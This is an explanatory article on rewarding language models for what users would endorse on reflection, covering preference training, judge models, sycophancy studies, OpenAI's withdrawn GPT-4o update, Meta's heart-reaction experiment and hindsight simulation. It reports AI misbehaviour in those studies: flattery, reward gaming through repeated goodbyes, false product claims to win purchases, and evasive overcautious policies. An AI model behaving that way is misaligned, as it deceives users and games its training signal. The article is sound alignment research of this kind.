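# Training language models on predictions of what people would endorse on reflection

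## What it means to reward a model for what people would endorse

Training on predicted endorsement is a family of methods for tuning language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers normally tune these models on signals of how much people like an answer when they read it. In these methods, a second language model instead predicts what the person would think of the answer with better information, after living with its consequences, or after longer thought, and that prediction becomes the reward. The idea is new and few people have tested it directly, but it changes only one part of a standard training procedure.

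### How preference training works

After its initial training, a language model continues text. It needs further training, much of it on comparisons, to answer questions the way people want. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes two responses to a prompt, such as a user's question. A human rater picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these picks to train a separate network, the reward model, which outputs a single number for any response.

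The usual recipe for the reward model goes back to a statistical treatment of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of how Meta built its social chatbots, write the quantity that training has to make small as

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

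Here x is the conversation so far, y_c is the response the rater chose, y_r is the one she rejected, and r is the score the reward model gives a response. The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the rater would choose y_c. If both responses get the same score, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. The loss depends only on this difference, not on whether either response was good or why the rater chose as she did.

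Developers then train the policy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a loop in which the model gets a prompt and writes responses, reward signals score them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Developers can combine several signals with different weights, such as correctness, safety, and whether users like the answer. They usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because a reward model's scores become unreliable for responses unlike any that raters compared. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

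Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model to compare responses instead. This judge model reads the prompt, the two responses, and an instruction such as "which response is more helpful?", then returns a verdict or a score. Developers can use its output to train a reward model, as they would with human choices, or use it directly as the reward. This variant is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

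Replacing human raters with a judge model saves money and also makes the standard of comparison easier to change. Developers can steer a rater's own standard only through guidelines and training, whereas a judge model works from a written question that anyone can rewrite. Developers can replace "which response is more helpful?" with an endorsement prompt, an instruction such as "which response would this user endorse a year from now?", and leave the rest of the training process unchanged.

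### Four ways to judge one answer

Suppose a user has $30,000 in savings and asks a chatbot whether to put it into a friend's catering business. One response encourages her, saying that it is brave to back someone you believe in and that good things come to people who take chances. The other warns that she may not be able to get the money out again, that it is most of what she has, and that the friendship may suffer. It also says she should at least ask to see the accounts.

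Immediate approval is how she rates each response as she reads it, before acting on it or thinking further. Her tone shows that she is excited about the idea, so she probably rates the encouraging response best.

Reflective endorsement is the judgment she would make after adequate thought, and it comes in three kinds. Informed endorsement is what she would approve if she knew the relevant facts but kept her current values. Suppose the friend already owes money to two suppliers. She still wants her savings safe and her friend to do well, but if she knew about the debts, she would likely prefer the response with the advice to look at the accounts.

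Retrospective endorsement is what she approves of or regrets after living with the consequences, so it depends partly on luck. If the business fails, she wishes she had listened to the cautious response. If it thrives, she may remember the encouraging response warmly and the cautious one as timid, even though the cautious one was better advice given what anyone could have known at the time.

Deliberated endorsement is what she would approve after weighing reasons, which may change her values as well as her beliefs. A week of thought might convince her that standing by this friend matters more to her than the money, and that she can bear the loss. Or she might notice that she had been treating the investment as a test of the friendship, and dislike that. In either case, she may find that neither response addressed what matters to her.

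The three kinds of judgment can therefore disagree, and none of them favours caution by definition. Anyone proposing a scheme to reward "what people would endorse" has to specify which kind of judgment it predicts, and show that its judge isn't just picking whichever response contains the warnings.

### Do approval and later judgment really come apart?

Researchers have looked for the gap mostly in personal advice, where there are no correct answers to check against and flattery is easy. They usually call the failure sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users because it pleases them, whether or not the facts warrant it.

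Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring how common it is. They ran 11 models on, among other things, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had found the writer at fault in every post the researchers chose. The models, on average, cleared the writer in 51% of them. On open-ended requests for advice, the models affirmed what the user had done 47% more than human advisers did. (A judge model did the labelling for the advice requests. Its split between affirming and non-affirming responses held up against human annotators. Its finer categories did not, and the main results leave them out.)

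Two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants then tested how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 people read a post about a quarrel from the forum, imagined they had written it, and saw a response that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which had hidden instructions to treat their conduct as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were in the flattering condition, as a percentage of the average rating in the critical condition.

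| Participant's rating | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Would use it again for such questions | +13% | +13% |

People gave higher ratings to the version that left them surer of themselves and less inclined to repair the relationship. They filled in every scale straight after the exchange, so the ratings don't show whether they would have regretted this a month later. The researchers revealed the set-up only at the very end and did not ask for a second rating. A rating from people who knew the model had been told to agree with them would have measured informed endorsement fairly directly. The contrast in the live experiment is also starker than in the savings example. The critical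 version was told to treat the user's actions as morally unacceptable, so the experiment compares validation with condemnation. A balanced response might have earned ratings much closer to those of the flattering one.

Actual regret appears in a small number of real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, using a tool that produces summaries without exposing the raw text. They searched for conversations that could disempower users, which they define as leading them to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common severe type, distortion of the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

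For the ratings, Sharma and colleagues used conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower at rates above the baseline. The researchers also found about 50 instances in which users had sent partners, relatives and exes messages that the AI had drafted or coached. Many of these users came back to express regret, and some wrote, "It wasn't me."

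By contrast, a second group of about 50 users had taken up conspiracy theories that the AI had validated, and had acted on them by ending relationships, filing documents, or sending confrontational messages. Some lost money or ended up isolated, but most expressed continued belief and no regret. Retrospective endorsement gives the wrong training signal in these cases, because the users had lived with the consequences and, if asked, would presumably still have endorsed the conversation. Informed endorsement, meaning what they would say if they knew the theory was false, gives a different signal.

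The study's ratings and regrets come from different sets of conversations, so it does not show whether any one person approved a response and later regretted it. A regret was also visible only if the user voiced it to Claude in the same conversation. The figure of 50 is therefore weak evidence of how often people regret what they approved. Sharma and colleagues also say that the high ratings may reflect a robust human wish to defer. If so, some of these users might still approve however long they thought about it.

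Following advice is also easy to mistake for endorsing it. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had people talk with an AI for 20 minutes, and *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that participants later said they had followed its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. People don't follow AI advice unconditionally, though. *Tailored to you* also notes that Landes and colleagues (2026) found that few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. In Luettgau's study, following the advice did not improve participants' well-being, according to Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) in *Position*. A developer who counted "the user did what the model suggested" as a success would still have scored those conversations highly. But the well-being result doesn't show that participants regretted following the advice, since someone can be glad of advice that made her no happier.

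### What happens when developers train on live reactions

The gap between approval and later judgment matters more if training widens it, which could happen through the reward model. Sharma and colleagues examined a preference model (also called a reward model) that had been explicitly trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. On synthetic prompts, it sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher, and a policy trained to raise those scores would develop the same tendency.

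On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. By Sunday the 27th, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI attributes the sycophancy partly to a reward signal that the update added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, and the company believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Checks before launch did not catch the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off,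 but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said more bluntly that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

It is hard to say how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal contributed to the problem. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, the update also changed how the model handled memory and fresher data, and neither post reports a training run without the thumbs signal. There is better evidence that the checks failed. OpenAI asked whether users liked the model and found that they did, but this did not reveal the behaviour it withdrew three days later.

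Meta published the cleaner experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The team used the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the company's assistant, partly because it seemed to reflect more than a passing mood. When the share of hearts among a new user's first-day reactions was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher; for thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. Users leave a heart on only about one message in a thousand, so the team raised the share of hearts to 10% in a training set of a million examples. They then trained a model, P[Love], to estimate the chance that a response gets a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, P[Love]'s average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that real users gave.

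They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to P[Love], which was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one, from about 0.10% of messages to 0.11% and 0.13%. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, and the tone became bubbly. People tend to leave hearts as they end a conversation, so the policy learned to say goodbye more often. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%, and the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still continuing the conversation. P[Love] also scored proper refusals low and was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

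The link between hearts and retention is the closest this work comes to measuring a later judgment, but it does so only loosely. The link is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the hearts had anything to do with people coming back. Coming back is also a behaviour rather than a judgment, and people return to many things they wish they used less.

For the social chatbots in *CharacterFlywheel*, another team at Meta trained models on several such signals, thumbs-up among them, and decided against optimising them directly. Nie and colleagues list the reasons:

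- Users skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final concrete answer, so a model of thumbs-up favours long answers over questions.
- They often give it at the end of a conversation, among the thank-yous and good-nights. The researchers connect this with the sycophancy OpenAI had reported.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others. A reward model can score well by detecting the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply.
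- The reaction may reflect how the user already felt a turn earlier.

They used the signals only in a minor role, to help rank candidate responses when choosing training examples, and relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators. One version of the chatbot beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time on the reward model trained on user traffic, but depth of engagement among real users then fell by 2.9%. The stated goal was engagement, not what users would endorse on reflection, and the thumbs-up was too easy to game even as a measure of engagement.

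### Asking people later

Designers of recommender systems, the software that chooses the next video or post, met this problem earlier. Systems optimized for clicks promoted clickbait, so designers turned to other measures. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) warn in *What are you optimizing for?* that switching from clicks to time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Designers usually fix each new measure only after the damage is widespread.

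Stray and colleagues propose instead that the system show the user a summary of what it recommended over the past month and how she used it, invite her to reflect for a while, and then ask her to rate how happy she is with the system or how well it fits her goals. The summary makes the rating informed, looking back over a month makes it retrospective, and the time to reflect adds a little deliberation. They note that many people report watching more television than they endorse in retrospect, and that some technology companies already use versions of this idea, called "the regret test". They give no results from those uses, and the case for preferring such ratings to immediate ones rests on arguments from philosophy, bioethics and AI alignment.

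The proposal is hard to apply to language models, first because training requires so many ratings. Han and colleagues trained their assistant in one to two days, over roughly 10,000 steps with 128 examples per step and four candidate responses per prompt, which makes about five million responses to score. Developers can't wait a month for each rating, and a rating of the whole month would not show which of several hundred answers had earned it. Platforms also rarely find out whether a conversation later changed what the user did or helped with her problem, according to Anderson and colleagues, who argue for an opt-in mode optimised for long-term well-being. Han and colleagues could check P[Love] against ten live tests because every heart is recorded, and they caution that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model.

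Preference training faces another obstacle that no budget can remove. It compares two responses, but a person can live with the consequences of only one. The user with the savings either invests or does not. Her regret a year later is evidence about the answer she followed, but not about how the other would have turned out. Most responses that a policy writes during training never reach anyone.

A judge model can evaluate both responses in seconds, whether or not anyone has acted on them. Developers can give it the endorsement prompt alone, or they can first generate the likely consequences and include those too. Either way, its verdict is a guess about a judgment that, in nearly every case, no one has recorded.

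## Asking a judge model directly what the person would endorse

The easiest way to predict what a person would endorse is to ask a judge model directly. With this method, developers don't simulate consequences or collect data from real people, so the results depend on how they word the question and what they do with the answer.

### What goes into the question

The question "which response would this user endorse a year from now?" settles four things, and a developer could settle each of them differently.

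One choice in writing the prompt is whose standpoint the judge should take. If the prompt says "this user", the judge has to predict what a particular person would endorse. The prompt could instead name a typical user, a wise adviser, or everyone the answer affects. When the user with $30,000 asks about the catering business, the people affected include her friend, who would probably endorse the encouraging response until the money ran out. A wise adviser's view is easier to predict because the judge doesn't need to know anything about the user. But the reward then depends on the judge's idea of wisdom, which she may not share.

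The idealising condition is the phrase that moves the question away from immediate approval. "If she knew all the relevant facts" specifies informed endorsement, "after a week of talking it over with people she trusts" specifies deliberated endorsement, and "a year from now" specifies retrospective endorsement. "Once she has calmed down" is weaker than these because it removes a mood without adding facts or reasons. "On reflection" alone leaves the choice of condition to the judge model.

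These conditions can require a lot of reasoning from the judge. It hasn't been told that the friend owes money to two suppliers, so it has to guess which facts might exist. "A year from now" also requires it to forecast how the business will do. Suppose the judge estimates a 60% chance that the business fails, and a probability of 0.9 that she would endorse the cautious response if it fails and 0.3 if it thrives. Its answer should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. A judge that answers with a single letter does this calculation implicitly, if at all.

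A developer also has to choose whether the person is endorsing the response as advice, the whole conversation, or its effect on her life. She could think the cautious response was good advice and still wish she had never asked, because turning her friend down ended the friendship.

If the judge must choose between responses A and B, it can't report that the person would endorse neither. Scoring each response from 1 to 10 lets it rate both as poor, but it has to use the scale consistently across millions of unrelated conversations.

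### Three questions about one pair of responses

Response A is the cautious one, and response B is the encouraging one. The table shows an endorsement prompt alongside two questions developers could ask about the same pair.

| | "Which response is better?" | "Which would this user prefer?" | "Which would this user endorse on reflection?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge estimates | Quality, by a standard the prompt leaves open | Her choice as she reads | Her choice after adequate thought |
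| What it needs to know | The subject | Her tastes and mood | Her values, the facts she lacks, and how she changes her mind |
| What could show it wrong | Expert or crowd ratings | Her own rating | Her own later judgment, which usually no one has |

For "prefer", her excitement is the best evidence available and B should win. For "endorse on reflection", A probably should.

The difference between "endorse" and "better" is less certain. A judge asked which response is "better" has no person to predict, so it applies the standard it learned in training. If the judge is well trained, that standard may already include that people should look at the accounts before they invest. The judge would then choose A under both wordings, and the "endorse" rating would be no different from an ordinary AI rating. Finding out whether this happens requires tests that vary the wording.

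The judge also has very little information about her. Her message shows that she is excited, has savings, and likes her friend, but not how she takes losses or whether she still regrets some earlier chance she turned down. So the judge is in effect predicting what anyone who would send this message would endorse. That may be enough to predict approval, since most people enjoy encouragement, but people who send identical messages may differ a good deal in what they would endorse.

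### From a verdict to a reward

The method of turning a written question into a reward predates the idea of asking about endorsement. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed much of it at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*, where they tried to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered provocative prompts, criticised its answers against a written principle, and rewrote them. The researchers then trained a new model on the rewrites.

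In the second stage, a judge model compared pairs of that model's responses. Its prompt contained the conversation, a principle for choosing between the responses, the two responses labeled (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. They trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. At a given level of helpfulness, human raters found the resulting assistant less harmful than ones trained on human feedback alone.

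A developer can reuse all of this and change only the principle. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the developer can read off the judge's probabilities for "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to one, without having the judge write out a verdict. Suppose the judge sees the endorsement prompt with the cautious response listed first and gives that response a probability of 0.70.

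Listing the cautious response second may change its score. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, asked Google's PaLM 2 models to compare summaries in both orders. The largest model picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. To correct for this, they averaged the results from the two orders. If the cautious response gets 0.70 when listed first but only 0.54 when listed second, its final label is (0.70 + 0.54) / 2 = 0.62. Averaging cancels the preference for a position, but it can't restore information the judge never supplied. A judge that gives 0.90 in one order and 0.14 in the other ends up at 0.52, which is close to chance.

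The developer can now train a reward model on the label. The usual loss treats one response as the outright winner. With a label of 0.62, it splits in two:

$$L = -\big[\,0.62 \log \sigma(\Delta) + 0.38 \log(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\big], \qquad \Delta = r(x, y_A) - r(x, y_B)$$

The loss is smallest when σ(Δ) equals 0.62, which means Δ is the log-odds of the label, log(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.49. The reward model therefore learns to score the cautious response about half a point above the encouraging one. If the developer had rounded the label up to 1, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and a marginal verdict would count as much as an overwhelming one.

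Bai and colleagues got much better results from such soft labels than from rounded ones. They suspect this is because their judge was well calibrated, meaning its probabilities roughly matched how often it was right. They could check this because they had written 438 test comparisons and already decided which response was better in each. Developers who ask about endorsement normally have no such answers. They can't tell whether 0.62 is a fair estimate of what the user would conclude or only reflects that the judge found one answer slightly more natural, and the score goes into the reward either way.

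When the judge reasons in writing before it answers, its probabilities usually land near 0 or 1, because it has settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning. Bai and colleagues clamped these probabilities to between 0.40 and 0.60, because otherwise the policy learned to give more extreme responses. A verdict of 0.99 (log-odds of 4.6) therefore becomes 0.60 (log-odds of 0.41), which favors the same answer with much less confidence.

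Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. They asked the judge to rate a single response from 1 to 10, read off the probability of each number, and took the weighted average:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.2 to 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. The researchers rescaled scores to run from −1 to 1 and used the result directly as the reward. If the rescaling is linear, 7.1 becomes about 0.36.

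Human raters preferred the directly scored policy's summaries to those of a policy trained through a reward model in 60% of pairs, or 56% after a correction for length. Lee and colleagues think reward models become less accurate as training moves the policy away from the responses the reward models learned from.

Direct scoring calls the judge once for every response the policy writes, or about five million times in a run like Meta's experiment with heart reactions. That pushes developers towards small judges, and Lee and colleagues used their smallest one for their direct-scoring experiment. This is a problem for predicting endorsement, because their smallest judge agreed with human choices between summaries 62.7% of the time, against 78.0% for the largest, and predicting what someone would think after reflection is presumably no easier than choosing a summary.

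### What could show the judge wrong

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes AI feedback as replacing P_human, the probability that a human prefers one response to the other, with a judge's estimate, P_AI. The survey's main questions are how closely P_AI matches P_human and how bias in P_AI affects later training.

For immediate approval, researchers can answer the question about matching. Lee and colleagues compared their judge's choices with recorded human ones. The best prompts matched 78% of the time on summaries, 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness. Earlier researchers had estimated that human annotators agreed with one another on 73–77% of the summary comparisons, so the judge was about as good a guide to one person's choice as another person would be. (Lee and colleagues had kept only the summary comparisons where the human was highly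 confident, which may have helped.)

They then trained policies on each kind of feedback and had people compare the results:

| | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Responses rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

This is good evidence that a judge model can stand in for a human rater, even with models from 2023. But every rater judged on the spot. The results therefore support replacing a rater's immediate approval with a judge's prediction of it, but they don't show whether a judge can predict what people would endorse on reflection.

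An endorsement prompt replaces P_human with the probability that this user would choose one response after adequate thought. A developer could measure agreement with that probability only after someone had gathered reflective judgments from real people. Asking the judge directly is convenient because it skips that step.

A reward model can agree with people's choices less often and still produce a better policy. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models for summaries on labels from different prompts. The one trained on labels from a plain prompt matched held-out human choices 77.9% of the time. The one trained on labels from a detailed prompt with written reasoning matched only 74.2%, but it produced the better policy. They concluded that judging a reward model ultimately requires training a policy with it and having people evaluate the policy's output. For endorsement, that would mean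 asking people what they think of the trained policy's advice after they have had time to reflect on it.

### One broad principle or many narrow ones

"Endorse on reflection" is a very broad instruction, and it's reasonable to doubt that a judge can get anything definite from it. Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested a comparable case in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, where they asked whether the single principle of doing what is best for humanity could replace a list of principles about particular faults.

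The researchers expressed the single idea in nine wordings and drew one for each comparison. In one of them, they asked which response would appeal to "someone who deeply loves humanity and has humanity's best interests at heart". This is close in form to an endorsement prompt, since the judge has to predict what an idealised person would prefer, though that person isn't the user.

The specific principles targeted five faults, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation. In the cleanest comparison, the researchers changed only the principles and kept the same questions, responses and judge. They then tested each reward model on questions with one harmless answer and one risky one. The reward model trained on the broad principle did only a little worse on average than the one trained on the specific principles, and for some faults it did nearly as well.

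It did worst on an AI's insistence on having an identity of its own, where it chose the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is more weakly connected to the good of humanity. If that is right, an endorsement prompt may work well where the answer is obvious, as with crude flattery, and badly where the judge must take several steps to work out what a person would endorse, as with the savings question.

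The broad principle was effective on these subtler traits only at 175 billion parameters, the largest size the researchers tried. It did better than they expected on ordinary harmfulness. With a wider range of training questions, it beat a reward model trained on human feedback at picking the less harmful of two responses, on 500 pairs where four crowdworkers had agreed.

A policy trained on the broad principle with AI feedback alone peaked after about 250 steps and then became evasive. When the researchers asked what it would do to protect something essential for its survival, it recommended trusted human experts and offered to help with simpler tasks. A second policy, whose reward model had also learned from human comparisons about helpfulness, stayed useful and was nearly as harmless as one trained on explicit harmlessness principles. Bai and colleagues had found that when they trained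 for too long, their policy began telling people who sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". A judge could plausibly decide that people would endorse either habit on reflection.

Kundu and colleagues were themselves uneasy about leaving important normative questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) develops this concern, arguing that the judge interprets a phrase like "good for humanity" using its training data, so its interpretation may favour the perspectives best represented there, and developers may not notice before release. The same would hold for "on reflection", since the training data on what people conclude after reflection presumably comes mostly from people who write their reflections down.

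Narrow principles have a different problem, because each was written for a specific purpose. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023) lists all 58 principles the company was then using. None is about what the user would endorse on reflection. Under one of them, the judge should pick the response that "least gives the impression of offering financial advice". A judge applying that principle to the savings question could easily favour the response that praises her courage over the one that tells her to look at the accounts.

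Anthropic also reported there that much longer and more specific principles tended to generalise worse, though it gave no figures. Kundu and colleagues found that specific principles gave finer control over particular harms. The two findings are compatible because Kundu's principles, though specific, each covered a single trait. Together they suggest that a prompt asking what a person would endorse should be short and name one idealising condition.

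Drawing prompts at random from a set that mixes "if she knew the facts" with "a year from now" would train the reward model on a blend of informed and retrospective endorsement, and no one could tell afterwards which of them a score represents. Both Anthropic teams drew prompts at random, and Bai and colleagues found that this made the reward model more robust, but their principles mostly restated one aim.

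Some developers now break a broad aim into a checklist, or rubric. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with the same title as the survey, describes how AI feedback has spread from comparing pairs of responses to providing rubric-based rewards in areas where no one can verify the answer. With a rubric for the savings question, a judge might check whether the response mentions that she could lose the money and whether it suggests looking at the accounts. A judge can make those checks reliably, but whoever wrote the rubric has already decided what she would endorse.

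### Scoring the user's next message

Developers can also get a prediction about a person without asking the judge for an opinion. In *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that people tend to thank an assistant after a good answer and complain after a bad one. They wrote ten positive replies, such as "That makes perfect sense!", and ten negative ones, such as "That makes no sense!", for each of three qualities: understanding, engagingness, and following instructions.

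A language model then plays the user. It writes nothing, and the researchers only measure how likely it would be to produce each reply after a given response. For one quality, with positive replies F⁺ and negative replies F⁻, the reward is

$$s = \frac{1}{|F^+|}\sum_{f \in F^+} \log p(f \mid x, y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F^-|}\sum_{f \in F^-} \log p(f \mid x, y)$$

If the positive replies have an average log-probability of −12 and the negative ones −14, the response scores 2. The final score is the average over the three qualities.

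When Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, simulated the user, the score picked the preferred response 66.4% of the time on average across eight sets of comparisons. Fine-tuning the simulated user on written feedback raised this to 71.0%. Guessing would get 50%, and a strong reward model trained on about a million annotated pairs got 76.3%.

Zhang and colleagues also used the scores for training. They had a model write several answers to each prompt and trained it to favour its highest-scoring answer over its lowest. On a benchmark where GPT-4 compares answers with a reference, Llama's length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.7% to 33.2%. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's fell from 29.7% to 28.8%, and improved only when the scores came from the fine-tuned version.

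The method predicts a person's immediate reaction. The user with the savings would most likely type "Thank you for your help" after reading that she is brave. The benchmarks also score the method on how well it matches preferences that raters gave on the spot.

The formula doesn't require an immediate reply, though. A developer could write replies dated a year later, such as "I'm glad you told me to look at the accounts", and measure their likelihood instead. Zhang and colleagues did not try this. Their method relies on chat models having learned how conversations continue, and few conversations in any training set are likely to resume a year later with news of how the advice turned out.

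### What laboratories have disclosed

The clearest reference to reflective endorsement in a laboratory's own documents is in the new version of *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026. It describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave and is written mainly for the model itself. In a passage on users' wellbeing, Anthropic tells Claude not to encourage excessive reliance on itself and defines acceptable forms of reliance as "those that a person would endorse on reflection".

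In one of Anthropic's examples, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in writing it. Unless she has said that she wants to improve, relying on Claude for code is fine, and the response she would endorse is the one she asked for. In another example, someone relies on Claude for emotional support. Claude can provide it, but should show that it cares about her having other support in her life. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

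The sentence is narrower than an endorsement prompt because it concerns reliance on the model, not the quality of a response. It also doesn't specify which kind of endorsement "on reflection" refers to. And it is an instruction to the policy about how to treat people, which a policy can follow even if no judge has ever scored its responses by that standard.

In its announcement of the new constitution, Anthropic said that it uses the document at various stages of training. It said that Claude also uses the document to produce synthetic data for training later models, including conversations, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. Such rankings can be used to train a reward model, so a judgment about what someone would endorse could affect the reward this way. But the announcement doesn't include the question Claude answers when it ranks responses or explain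 how a ranking becomes a score, so it's unclear how much the sentence about reliance affects the rankings.

Some evidence also comes from outside Anthropic. Late in 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's Amanda Askell soon confirmed that the document was part of Claude's training. A model that can recite a text has probably trained on it, since a model doesn't normally see the instructions given to its judge. The leak is therefore evidence that Anthropic teaches Claude the document, but it has little bearing on what Anthropic rewards.

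In 2025, after withdrawing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Retrospective endorsement would also serve this aim. Neither company's statement shows that it trains a model on a judge's prediction of what users would endorse.

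## Showing the judge simulated consequences before it rates

A judge that answers an endorsement prompt directly must forecast what will happen and guess what the person will think of it, usually in a single step. Hindsight simulation separates these tasks. One model generates the likely consequences of a response, and the evaluator reads them before rating the response. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation and tested it mainly on chatbots that advise shoppers.

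### Why a rating before the outcome rewards false hopes

In one scenario, a simulated customer needed a television with 8K resolution. She could see the prices of three sets, $1,021, $1,816 and $1,486. The chatbot could also see their specifications, and none had 8K. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told her that the sets at $1,021 and $1,486 did, so she bought the cheaper one. A chatbot trained with hindsight told her that none of them did, and she bought nothing.

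If she rates the first conversation before the television arrives, she can go only by what she expects. Liang and colleagues call this the foresight value of the conversation:

$$\overrightarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

Here z is her state of mind when the conversation ends, and b gives the probability she assigns to each possible state of the world, s. EU(s, z) is how well things would go for her on average if s were true and she acted on z.

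EU is an average over many possible courses of events. Any one of them, τ, running from the end of the conversation at step k to N steps later, has a hindsight value:

$$U(\tau) = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t; \theta)$$

The term r is what she gains or loses at step t from her action a in state s, given her preferences θ. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less.

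To estimate this value in advance, Liang and colleagues use a world model, which predicts outcomes. The expected hindsight value is

$$\overleftarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^{W}}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

The expected hindsight value differs from the foresight value only in using the world model's probabilities instead of hers. Suppose a set with 8K is worth 1 to her, a set without it −1, and no purchase 0. The false answer leaves her 90% sure that the $1,021 set has 8K, so its foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. After the honest answer she buys nothing, so its value is 0. Training on foresight therefore rewards the false answer. If the world model gives the set a 5% chance of having 8K, the false answer's expected hindsight value is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9, and the honest answer scores higher because its value is still 0.

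A policy can raise the foresight value by steering the customer to a better purchase or by making her more hopeful about a bad one. Raising her hopes is often easier, since a single false sentence can do it. Her state of mind affects the hindsight value only through what she buys, so talking her into a bad purchase lowers that value, however optimistic she was. Liang and colleagues use the term "positive illusion" for the behaviour that immediate ratings encourage, in which the chatbot invents or exaggerates good features and plays down bad ones. Sycophancy in deployed assistants has the same source, though here the customer has no opinion to flatter.

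They also prove a result about how far ahead the evaluator has to see. If rewards lie between a lowest value r_min and a highest value r_max, cutting the future off after N steps can distort the comparison between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. The proof assumes that the evaluator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The bound covers only the error from stopping the simulation early, not errors in the simulated steps.

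### From a conversation to a training signal

The marketplace version of the method has five steps.

1. The policy talks to a simulated customer, played by Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from Meta. The customer has one feature it must get and can see the prices, or in some scenarios not even those.
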